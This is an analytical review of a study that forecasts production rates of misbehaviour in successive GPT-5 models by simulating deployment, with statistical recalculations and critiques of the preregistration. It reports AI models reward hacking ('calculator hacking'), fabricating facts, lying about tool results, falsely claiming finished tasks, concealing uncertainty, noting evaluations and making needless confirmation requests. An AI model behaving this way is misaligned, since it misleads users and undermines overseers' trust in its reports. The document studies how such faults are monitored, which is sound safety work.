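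Sample size also limits the method. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. OpenAI therefore recommends the method as a complement to adversarial tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists the method among the company's current approaches.

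### The conversations and the graders

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026: roughly 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. All four are "Thinking" models, which reason before they reply. The sample excludes OpenAI employees, business accounts, temporary chats and file attachments, as well as traffic from the coding product Codex and from the interface other companies use to build on the models. The results therefore apply to consumer chat and cannot show whether the method would forecast how the same model behaves in another company's software.

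Of the 20 faults on the list, 11 concern disallowed or sensitive content, such as harassment, help with violent crime, and replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of misalignment, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to be working in the background. GPT-5 graded every reply, and for the misalignment faults it could also read the chain of thought. A grader needs the chain of thought to identify some of these faults. For example, a reply counts as "fabricated facts" if the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise.

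### GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect

Williams, Raymond and Carroll had described this approach in a December 2025 post on "production evaluations". OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that this research found OpenAI could predict whether true rates would have "very significant increases", but does not define "very significant". If such increases are rare, a forecaster who never predicts one will usually be right.

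The June 2026 paper gives much more to check. Its abstract mentions retrospective analyses of three earlier releases, but the paper reports forecasts for only two, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, because GPT-5 was the starting point. The table below shows the nine faults for which Williams and colleagues could also compare the forecasts with the Challenging Prompts. Figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5 real | GPT-5.1 simulated | GPT-5.1 real | GPT-5.2 simulated | GPT-5.2 real |
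|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 32.0 | 38.6 | 70.4 | 29.2 | 56.0 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 65.0 | 53.0 | 37.8 | 88.7 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 20.2 | 38.0 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 14.3 | 19.7 | 6.2 | 24.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 21.3 | 23.6 | 22.3 | 13.2 |
| Violence | 7.7 | 10.5 | 11.3 | 5.6 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 4.6 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 7.2 |
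| Self-harm | 5.6 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The simulation did fairly well for GPT-5.1. It correctly predicted the direction of change for seven of the nine faults, compared with four for the Challenging Prompts, and its median multiplicative error was 1.4×. Four faults more than doubled in real use (extremism, hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors), and the simulation showed a rise in all four but understated each one. Hateful content became 3.3 times as common in real use but only 1.7 times as common in the simulation.

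The results for GPT-5.2 were weaker. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for six of the nine faults, and the Challenging Prompts did so for five. The simulation's median error was 1.9×. But it forecast a fall for every fault, so it didn't distinguish those that would fall from those that would rise. The Challenging Prompts forecast eight falls and a tie. The simulation's forecasts would have falsely reassured a developer about sexual content and violent wrongdoing, which both became more common. It forecast less than half the eventual rate for sexual content and about a quarter for violent wrongdoing.

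The conversations left little room for hindsight to help. The GPT-5 sample ended on 11 November 2025 and the GPT-5.1 sample on 9 December, each before the next model's sample began, so OpenAI could have made both forecasts on time from the same prefixes. Williams and colleagues also reused graders that OpenAI had already validated for its system cards.

The researchers predicted the direction of each change by comparing the new model's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate, which cancels out errors that affect both simulations equally. They could instead have compared it with the old model's real rate, which a developer also knows before release. That rule would have got eight directions right for GPT-5.1 and five for GPT-5.2. The total is 13 out of 18 either way, so the choice did not inflate the method's overall score.

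Other choices are harder to check. Williams and colleagues improved the realism of their pipeline in spring 2026, when the real rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were already available, so they could have seen which changes made the forecasts for those models more accurate. They also took prefixes from the whole period each older model was in use, and later found signs that the most recent weeks might have worked better. The preregistration they filed in March 2026 covered only GPT-5.4, but 40 of the 60 forecast-outcome pairs used to calculate the paper's headline correlation of 0.91 come from the two retrospective studies.

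The list of faults also reflects some hindsight. Williams and colleagues scored the older releases on the categories they used for GPT-5.4, including a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. Nobody could have included that behaviour in a forecast for GPT-5.1 unless the audit in step 3 had found it first.

### Calculator hacking

That behaviour is *calculator hacking*, in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI regards this as a form of reward hacking, and its GPT-5.4 card lists it as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". Calculator hacking had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's chart of forecasts and outcomes. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic across the GPT-5 series.

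According to the paper, its automated audit "would have surfaced" calculator hacking "before release". OpenAI's announcement uses the same conditional in one place, but in another claims that the simulation "was able to surface calculator hacking before release". The Decoder wrote that the simulation "also uncovered hidden misbehavior". Only the conditional version fits the paper, which describes a retrospective detection. The post on production evaluations had reported the behaviour in December 2025, so the team already knew about it when they published the audit result in June 2026.

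Even so, the result is evidence that ordinary past requests can bring out a fault that is new to a model. The prefixes came from conversations with GPT-5, before the behaviour existed, and GPT-5.1 still produced it when replying to them. An audit based on hand-written tests would have needed someone to think of the possibility that a model might use a browser as a calculator.

The calculator hacking finding is much weaker evidence that the audit would have led to a warning in time. An audit of hundreds of thousands of replies is likely to turn up many oddities, and someone has to decide which are new, real and worth delaying a release for, which is easy when the answer is already known. Williams and colleagues do not report how many other candidates the audit produced or how highly calculator hacking would have ranked among them. They acknowledge that the finding is "limited positive evidence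 about sensitivity", since it rests on one relatively common behaviour. A harder test would be to give the replies to auditors who had never heard of calculator hacking, or to plant several invented faults at different rates and count how many the audit found.

The claim that nothing else was missed also depends on auditing. If similar automated checks review both the simulated and the real conversations, any fault they cannot recognise will be absent from both lists. A simulation can also find a behaviour but misjudge how often it occurs. For GPT-5.4, the simulated rate of calculator hacking was about one twenty-first of the real rate.

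### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outside researchers cannot repeat any of this with ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. The volunteers got free access to the models and agreed to have their transcripts released. The team drew 100,000 conversations at random, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply, and compared the fault rates in these replies with those in real use.

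The mean multiplicative error was 2.44× for prefixes from WildChat, compared with 1.75× for prefixes from recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat were also right about which of two models would do better on a given fault 63.9% of the time, significantly more often than chance. The loss of accuracy is smaller than one might expect, given that the WildChat conversations were two to three years old.

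Sheahan and Carroll (2026) published a companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, when OpenAI announced the method. The post covers more models and uses other measures.

| WildChat result | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | the same, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Faults tracked | 20 | 19 |
| Accuracy of the rates | mean error of 2.44× | 95% of estimates within about 11× |
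| Comparing models | right in 63.9% of pairs | mean rank correlation of 0.57 |
| Misalignment faults, grader sees reasoning | mean error of 2.5× | mean error of 3.6× |
| Misalignment faults, grader does not | mean error of 3.1× | mean error of 4.0× |

The two accounts are broadly compatible, but a mean error of 2.44× makes the estimates sound more usable than the companion post's range does. Under that range, an estimate of 10 cases per 100,000 could mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110, and one estimate in twenty is further off than that. The post is more favourable on ranking models, since a rank correlation of 0.57 would normally go with getting roughly 70% of pairs right. Perhaps the two older models differ more from the rest and are easier to rank.

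The rows on misalignment matter to outsiders, who usually cannot see a model's full reasoning. In both accounts the average error grows only modestly without that reasoning, and Williams and colleagues did not find the difference statistically significant. But Sheahan and Carroll found that the error for one fault, concealed uncertainty, roughly tripled, as one would expect when a grader can no longer compare what the model wrote privately with what it told the user.

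In the companion post, Sheahan and Carroll track eight misalignment faults. They write that the "raw multiplicative errors" for the six they consider most connected with agentic work, such as misreporting what a tool returned, were about 37 times as large as for the remaining categories. A multiplicative error cannot be smaller than 1×, so the mean error would be at least 37× for those six and at least 28× for all eight, but the post gives 3.6× for all eight. The two figures must come from different calculations, and Sheahan and Carroll do not explain the difference. It is still plausible that errors were larger for the agentic faults, because about 67% of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user turns and 3% consisted of a single greeting, which left little for an agent to do.

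The researchers had less freedom to choose conversations from WildChat than they would have had with private data, because the transcripts had been public for about two years and the sample was random. Replaying the chats also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, although nobody in 2023 could have chosen the chats with that in mind. The researchers did have freedom in how they scored the results. No preregistration covered the WildChat work, and the two accounts use different measures and lists of faults. The companion post adds biological risk and leaves out sexual content involving minors and evaluation awareness. It explains that some numbers may differ slightly because it includes additional models, but it does not explain the different list.

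Neither account compares WildChat with the previous-rate baseline. Outsiders could use that baseline only if developers published their production rates. Without those rates they also can't check a forecast, which is the main obstacle to applying the method to other companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge how 15 models from four companies replied to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with synthetic conversations, and the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of these models. Sheahan and Carroll say this may be because everyday chats reveal something about serious misalignment, or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults. With production rates from the other companies, outsiders could check whether either ranking matches behaviour in use.

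## The preregistered forecast for GPT-5.4

For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's researchers put their forecasts in a dated public registry before they looked at the outcomes. This makes it a much stronger test than the retrospective studies of the two earlier models, where they could have adjusted the method to fit the results. The simulation failed its main test because it did not beat the previous-rate baseline. It did beat forecasts derived from the Challenging Prompts, but nearly all of that advantage came from three faults that those forecasts predicted very poorly.

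### Three versions of the forecast

Williams and colleagues filed their first registration on 6 March 2026. It contained a forecast rate for each of the 20 faults, three hypotheses, a scoring rule and an outcome window of 12 to 26 March. The conversations they replayed came from GPT-5.2's use between 11 December and 31 January, so the newest was almost six weeks old when the window opened.

The team describes these forecasts as made before release, but seems to have filed them a day too late. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*, reported that the rollout began on Thursday 5 March. The system card has the same date, and the outcome window also counts its seven days from then. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that the model was "rolling out gradually", which may explain the discrepancy. The delay makes little difference to the test, because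 the forecasts still came before all the conversations in the outcome window.

After the release, the team made substantial changes to the simulation to make it more realistic, and on 20 April they filed new forecasts. They kept the same faults, window, hypotheses and scoring rule. They first looked at the outcomes on 21 April, so the April forecasts are outcome-blinded. Using the earlier simulation, OpenAI had estimated in the system card that GPT-5.4 would produce disallowed sexual content in 47 of every 100,000 replies. The April forecast was 92 per 100,000, and the real rate was 110.

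After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two errors in their registered baseline figures. They corrected both and made the corrected analysis the paper's main result. An appendix shows all three versions side by side.

### The hypotheses and the scoring rule

The team registered three hypotheses:

- H1, the primary hypothesis: the simulation's forecasts are more accurate than the previous-rate baseline across all 20 faults.
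- H2, a secondary hypothesis: the simulation's forecasts are more accurate than forecasts derived from the Challenging Prompts, across the nine faults that those prompts cover.
- H3: no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in ChatGPT traffic in more than about 0.003% of replies.

For H1 and H2, the researchers average the differences in NLL between the simulation and the baseline over the faults, and a negative average favours the simulation. When rates are as small as these, the difference for one fault is very nearly

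difference ≈ q ln(b / p) + p − b

where p is the simulation's forecast, b is the baseline's forecast and q is the real rate. If all three are in cases per 100,000 replies, the result is the difference in NLL per 100,000 replies. Multiplying all three rates by ten also multiplies the difference by ten. Being wrong by a factor of two therefore costs ten times as much for a fault that is ten times as common.

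The team used an exact sign-flip test to judge whether an average difference could be due to luck. If neither forecast were better in general, each fault's difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test keeps the size of each difference and tries every combination of plus and minus signs. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average favours the simulation at least as much as the observed average. Nine faults have 512 combinations and 20 faults have just over a million. The test treats the faults as independent, but they are not quite, because a single flaw in the simulation can distort several forecasts at once.

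### Results at each stage

The mean differences below are in NLL per 100,000 replies, and negative numbers favour the simulation.

| Forecasts | Baseline | Faults where the simulation did better | Mean difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March | Previous rate (H1) | 11 of 20 | +4.8 | 0.64 |
| Registered 6 March | Challenging Prompts (H2) | 7 of 9 | −5.8 | 0.13 |
| Registered 20 April | Previous rate (H1) | 12 of 20 | −7.8 | 0.20 |
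| Registered 20 April | Challenging Prompts (H2) | 8 of 9 | −9.2 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after 21 April | Previous rate (H1) | 11 of 20 | +3.2 | 0.66 |
| Corrected after 21 April | Challenging Prompts (H2) | 6 of 9 | −6.1 | 0.047 |

The forecasts of 6 March, the only ones that the team presents as made before release, did not significantly beat either baseline. By the score that OpenAI's researchers had chosen, simulating GPT-5.4 gave less accurate forecasts on average than copying GPT-5.2's rates would have.

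The April forecasts did better on both comparisons. Against the Challenging Prompts, 24 of the 512 sign combinations were as favourable, which gives p = 0.047. Two more would have pushed it above the usual threshold of 0.05. The number was only 3 before Williams and colleagues corrected a fault in that baseline. They write that the final result on H2 "should not be described as confirmatory", because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes. H2 was also one of two hypotheses that the team tested with NLL, and many statisticians would want a stricter threshold than 0.05 in that situation.

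OpenAI's public announcement of the method gives a more favourable account. In it, OpenAI writes that the GPT-5.4 predictions were "pre-registered" and that the simulation is "substantially better than baselines" for faults whose rates changed a lot. OpenAI does not mention the refiled forecasts or the failure of the primary hypothesis.

### What the corrections changed

One of the errors was in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which was miscopied into the registration as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. The simulation forecast a rate of 127.2 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 322.3, so the forecast was closer than the wrong baseline but further off than the correct one. The formula above gives a difference of about −121 with the wrong baseline and about +99 with the correct one. Averaged over 20 faults, this adds 11 to the H1 result and accounts for its whole change from −7.8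 to +3.2. The change in sign means that the simulation did worse than the previous-rate baseline, although it had first appeared to do better.

Williams and colleagues do not say whether the March registration contained the same error. If it did, correcting it would raise the March average from +4.8 to about +15.9.

The other error was in the code that produced the Challenging Prompts forecasts. Correcting it made those forecasts more accurate and cut the simulation's average lead from 9.2 to 6.1. The researchers reported both errors even though the errors had favoured the simulation. Corrections that count against researchers' own method are easier to trust, because researchers tend to look harder for mistakes when a result disappoints them.

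### A few faults decide the average

The table below compares the simulation with the previous-rate baseline for each fault, using the corrected figures. Rates are cases per 100,000 replies. The faults are ordered by how much they affect the H1 result, and a positive difference in the last column means the simulation did worse. The GPT-5.2 rates include the half case that the team adds to every count, so a few differ slightly from the raw rates.

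| Fault | GPT-5.2 real | GPT-5.4 simulated | GPT-5.4 real | Difference in NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | +13.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | −10.3 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | +7.6 |
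| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | +6.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | −6.0 |
| Mentioning an evaluation | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | −4.7 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | +3.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | −1.9 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | −1.6 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | −1.4 |
| Falsely claiming to have finished a task | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | +0.9 |
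| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | −0.8 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | −0.4 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | +0.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | +0.1 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 | −0.1 |
| Violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 0.0 |

If the signs are ignored, fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking make up 81% of the total in the last column, and adding concealed uncertainty brings the share to 85%. The 11 kinds of disallowed or sensitive content together make up 7%.

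The simulation was clearly better at forecasting lying about tools, which became three times as common as with GPT-5.2. Its forecast was within 5% of the new rate. It forecast that fabricated facts would fall by more than half, but the rate rose by a fifth. It also forecast that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but the rate tripled. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have done better on average, though with a p-value of about 0.4.

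Because so few faults matter, the test also had little chance of detecting a real advantage. If the simulation had done better on all three of the most influential faults by the margins in the table, and nothing else had changed, the p-value would still have been above 0.06, because all three signs are favourable by chance in one combination out of eight. The H1 result therefore fails to demonstrate skill, but it is only weak evidence that the simulation has none.

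A score that gives so much weight to common faults can also hide changes a developer would care about. GPT-5.4 encouraged harmful emotional reliance about two and a half times as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation had forecast a slight fall, but this error hardly affected the average.

### Why last time's rates were hard to beat

Williams and colleagues offer two explanations for the result on H1. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, and by their count nine of the 20 changed by less than 1.5×. When a rate barely changes, the previous-rate baseline is almost perfect, so even a small error makes the simulation less accurate than the baseline. For example, the rate of concealed uncertainty went from 244.0 to 246.8, while the simulation forecast 339.0. The simulation did better on faults whose rates changed more, since the previous-rate baseline always forecasts no change.

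Their other explanation is that the simulation has its own bias, which carries over from one model to the next. For example, it produced too little harassment for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. When the team replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations with GPT-5.2, the simulated harassment rate was 37.6 and the real rate was 56.0. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 36.5 and the real rate was 63.4.

A developer could measure this kind of bias before a release using only the old model. Scaling the GPT-5.4 forecast for harassment up by the GPT-5.2 shortfall would have given about 54, much closer to the real rate. But the adjustment is not reliable, because it would also have lowered the forecast for sexual content from 92 to about 81, further from the real rate of 110.

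Together these explanations account well for the loss on fabricated facts, whose real rate changed little, but not for the loss on calculator hacking, whose real rate changed a lot.

### A line through three points

The comparison with the Challenging Prompts required a way to turn test scores into production rates. For each of the nine faults, the team fitted the line

ln(production rate) = α ln(unsafe share of test replies) + β

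to the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They then entered GPT-5.4's test score to get a forecast. The number α sets the slope of the line and β sets its height. Even a close fit to three points would mean little.

The table shows three faults for which the forecast was poor. Each cell for the older models gives the share of unsafe replies in the test, followed by the production rate per 100,000 replies.

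| Fault | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 test | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4%; 31.0 | 16.3%; 23.6 | 7.7%; 13.2 | 0.0% | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content | 5.4%; 69.4 | 6.6%; 53.0 | 3.9%; 88.7 | 6.7% | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Extremism | 0.0%; 0.1 | 0.0%; 2.0 | 0.0%; 0.8 | 0.0% | 0.1 | 4.6 |

GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the test prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, which OpenAI described in the system card as a statistically significant improvement. Because zero has no logarithm, the team added half a case to the count, as it usually does. This makes the forecast depend on the number of prompts in the test. With the slope of about 0.8 that the published figures imply, the same perfect score on a quarter as many prompts would have led to a forecast about three times as high. The actual forecast was 0.7, and the real rate was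 about sixteen times that.

For sexual content, the fitted line sloped the wrong way, so worse test scores produced lower forecasts. Among the three older models, GPT-5.2 had the best test score but the highest production rate, and GPT-5.1 had the worst test score but the lowest production rate. GPT-5.4 did worse on the test than GPT-5.2, so the line forecast a fall from 88.7 to 53.9, but the real rate rose to 110.2. A forecast based only on whether the test score had improved or worsened would have correctly predicted a rise.

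All three older models had perfect scores on extremism, so their scores could not determine a slope. Any slope must have come from the added half cases, whose effect varies slightly between models if the number of prompts does.

Over the nine faults, the simulation beat the Challenging Prompts forecasts by a total of 55 in NLL per 100,000 replies, and these three faults accounted for 53 of that. On the other six, the two methods were about equal, and the same sign-flip test would give p = 0.38. This shows that the simulation mainly beat a poor method of conversion. It is not a fairer test of H2, because dropping the three faults after seeing the results would be post-hoc fitting.

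Williams and colleagues regard the Challenging Prompts as a strong baseline because the prompts come from real traffic. They also fixed the equation in the registration, so they did not pick a weak baseline after seeing the outcomes. Still, the H2 result is better evidence against the fitted lines than against the prompts themselves.

### The calculator-hacking miss

The simulation's largest error was for calculator hacking. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Chance in sampling cannot explain this gap. If the simulation used about 200,000 conversations, the size of the GPT-5.2 sample, the forecast came from about three replies marked as calculator hacking, whereas the real rate would have produced about 70.

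Two kinds of problem could cause such an error. Users may bring GPT-5.4 different requests from those they brought GPT-5.2, which is a change in traffic. Or the simulation may handle the same request differently from the real product, which is a lack of fidelity. To separate them, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. The replay rate from this exercise splits the overall error into two factors:

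forecast / real rate = (forecast / replay rate) × (replay rate / real rate)

The forecast and the replay rate use the same model and simulation, so any gap between them reflects the change in traffic. The replay rate and the real rate involve the same model and traffic, so a gap between them reflects the simulation's fidelity. These two gaps can partly cancel, so a forecast may be accurate despite two opposite errors.

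The largest errors arose mainly because the simulation didn't match real use closely enough. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfectly faithful simulation, the largest error for any of the 20 faults would have been about 2.5×, so the mismatch must account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator-hacking error. They suspect that most of the mismatch arose because the simulation generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. They don't identify which difference made calculator hacking so rare in the simulation.

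OpenAI calls the finding "good news" because it expects fidelity to be easier to improve than forecasts of what users will ask. This view has some support. If the March and April versions used the same baseline figures, the changes to the simulation improved the H1 average by almost 13 and the H2 average by more than 3, and the team made them before seeing the outcomes. But the 21× miss remained after those changes.

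An experiment with simulated tools gives further support. The team took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent, and had a language model imitate the tools that the agent called. A judge built on GPT-5.4 compared a real continuation of each session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

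When the team replayed GPT-5.4's Codex sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misaligned behaviour were also close to the real ones. This tests only the simulation's fidelity, and in a different product. The paper includes forecasts for the next model, GPT-5.5, in Codex, but doesn't compare them with outcomes. A new preregistered forecast for ChatGPT, made with the repaired simulation, would be a much better test of whether the large errors have gone.

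A developer cannot yet tell which forecast will be wrong by a factor of 21. Anyone who relied on the April forecast would have concluded that calculator hacking was nearly solved. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that such large errors limit how much anyone can trust the current method.

### Looking for faults that nobody had listed

H3 concerned new kinds of misalignment, which a list of known faults cannot include. After the release, the team ran an automated audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kinds, a result they describe as consistent with H3.

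The team derived the threshold of about 0.003% by assuming that its audit would find any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample of about 700,000 conversations. A behaviour that occurs in 2.86 of every 100,000 replies should appear about 20 times in a sample of that size, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The team allowed for up to ten new behaviours, so the chance that the audit would miss one or more that are at least this common is at most 5%.

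This calculation accounts only for chance in sampling. It assumes that the audit never overlooks a new behaviour with ten or more examples and that the reviewers always accept it as new. Ten examples among 700,000 conversations are easy to miss. If the audit found only half of such behaviours, the chance of missing one at the threshold would be about 50%, not 0.5%. The team's one example of a successful detection, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, was far more common than this threshold.

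A behaviour counted as new only if reviewers could not assign it to one of the 20 faults already on the list, and some of those faults are broad. "Lying about tools", for example, covers both misstating what a tool returned and inventing tool results. If the list had contained only this fault, a reviewer might have filed calculator hacking under it and reported nothing new.

Someone who knew nothing about GPT-5.4 could also have forecast that no new misbehaviour would appear. As far as the team knows, the same guess would have been right for GPT-5.2 and wrong only for GPT-5.1. So even if H3 is true, it does not show that the simulation can anticipate new faults. To show that, an audit of a simulation would have to identify a new fault before a release, and real conversations would then have to confirm it.

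## The published figures recalculated against simple rules

The public case for deployment simulation rests mostly on three figures. For faults whose real rate changed by at least 1.5×, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the Challenging Prompts. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.91 across 60 pairs. OpenAI gives the median multiplicative error as 1.5×. The Decoder listed the 92% figure among the key points of its article.

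Williams and colleagues don't compare any of these figures with a rule that ignores the new model, but they published enough rates to make that comparison possible. The recalculations below are this report's own and use the rounded rates in the paper's tables. The rules were chosen after the outcomes were known, which is a form of post-hoc fitting, so the recalculations can illustrate how well a simple rule would have done but can't refute the paper.

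### Twelve directions out of thirteen

The comparison of directions covers the nine faults tested with the Challenging Prompts across three releases, for a total of 27 cases. The table shows the 13 cases in which the real rate changed by at least 1.5×, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last two columns score two rules that need no test of the new model. The first rule is that every rate will rise, and the second is that each rate will reverse its last change. The second rule cannot be applied to GPT-5.1 because there is no earlier change to reverse.

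| New model | Fault | Real rate, old → new | Simulation | Challenging Prompts | "Always up" | "Last change reverses" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Extremism | 0.1 → 2.0 | right | tie | right | – |
| GPT-5.1 | Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 → 9.4 | right | right | right | – |
| GPT-5.1 | Hate | 11.4 → 38.0 | right | right | right | – |
| GPT-5.1 | Harassment | 32.0 → 70.4 | right | right | right | – |
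| GPT-5.1 | Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 → 19.7 | right | wrong | wrong | – |
| GPT-5.2 | Extremism | 2.0 → 0.8 | right | tie | wrong | right |
| GPT-5.2 | Hate | 38.0 → 17.8 | right | right | wrong | right |
| GPT-5.2 | Non-violent wrongdoing | 23.6 → 13.2 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| GPT-5.2 | Sexual content | 53.0 → 88.7 | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| GPT-5.4 | Extremism | 0.8 → 4.6 | right | tie | right | right |
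| GPT-5.4 | Hate | 17.8 → 39.0 | right | right | right | right |
| GPT-5.4 | Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 → 12.3 | right | right | right | right |
| GPT-5.4 | Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 → 15.9 | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| **Total right** | | | **12 of 13** | **7 of 13** | **8 of 13** | **7 of 8** |

Only four of the 13 cases belong to GPT-5.4, the model with the preregistered forecast, and the other nine come from the retrospective studies. The Decoder's article makes this easy to miss because it describes the preregistered GPT-5.4 forecasts and the list of 20 faults just before it gives the 92%. On the four GPT-5.4 cases, the simulation and the reversal rule were right every time, "always up" three times and the Challenging Prompts twice.

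Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses are ties. No model gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so the test scores never changed, and the paper counts a tie as a wrong answer. That is fair to a developer who wants to know which way a rate will go, since a tie doesn't indicate a direction. But it makes the 54% score look like the result of guessing, when the test produced no prediction in three of the 13 cases. Counting each tie as half right would raise the score to 65%. On the ten cases without a tie, the Challenging Prompts got seven right and the simulation got nine.

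The simulation's record on extremism also rests on very few cases. Its forecasts moved from 0.7 to 1.3 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.1, from 1.9 to 1.3 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.8 to 1.3 for GPT-5.4. If each simulation used about 200,000 conversations and we remove the half case that the team adds to every count, the number of marked replies went from one to two, from three to two and from one to two, so a single reply decided the direction each time. The simulation may have detected a real change all three times, but chance could also have produced three correct directions.

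"Always up" scored 62% on the large changes, a little better than the Challenging Prompts, because eight of the 13 were rises. Across all 27 cases, only 14 rates rose, so the rule's score drops to 52%, well below the simulation's 74%.

On all 18 cases with an earlier change, the reversal rule was right 11 times and the simulation 13. On the eight selected cases where the rule applies, each was right seven times, but the rule's higher score there depends on a choice of cases that nobody could have made in advance. The rule can succeed when a rate fluctuates around a fairly stable level, because a lower reading will tend to follow an unusually high one. The rate of hateful content, for example, went from 11.4 to 38.0, then to 17.8 and then to 39.0, so predicting a reversal would have been right twice. A developer that sees a fault become more common also has a reason to work on it before the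 next release.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

The same objection applies to the 92%. Before a release, a developer does not know which rates will change by 1.5×, so it cannot know which forecasts belong to the group that was right 12 times out of 13.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows how badly this type of selection can mislead. If people check forecasts only after a disaster, a forecaster can do well by always predicting disaster. In the paper's simulated example, each outcome is the sum of a part that a good forecaster can know and a part that is pure chance. One forecaster states the knowable part exactly. Another, called the extremist, always adds 2.5 to it, although the outcomes have a standard deviation of only 1. Over 10,000 outcomes, the good forecaster has a mean error of 0.64 and the extremist 2.51. But on the highest 5% of outcomes,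 the extremist has the lower mean error, 1.16 compared with 1.35.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives an everyday example, in which a grocery item sells 1,234 times in one day. Ideal forecasts for such items would have averaged less than 1,234, contrary to what most people would say, because the day's best-selling items include some that sold unusually well by luck. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast, which is known in advance, instead of by the outcome.

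The table below does this for the direction of change. Its third row includes only the cases in which the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5× from the old model's simulated rate to the new model's.

| Cases kept | Number | Simulation | Challenging Prompts | "Always up" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| Real rate changed by at least 1.5× | 13 | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| Simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5× | 12 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
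| Real rate changed by less than 1.5× | 14 | 8 | 9 | 6 |

When the simulation forecast a large change, it got the direction right in 10 of 12 cases, or 83%. This is the figure a developer could use, because it covers forecasts that can be identified before release. It is lower than 92% but still good, and the simulation still does better than both rival methods. A slightly lower threshold would add one case that it got right and one that it got wrong. Choosing cases by outcome therefore inflated the simulation's directional accuracy only moderately. This makes sense because keeping only large changes, which can go either way, doesn't favour forecasts of a rise or of a fall.

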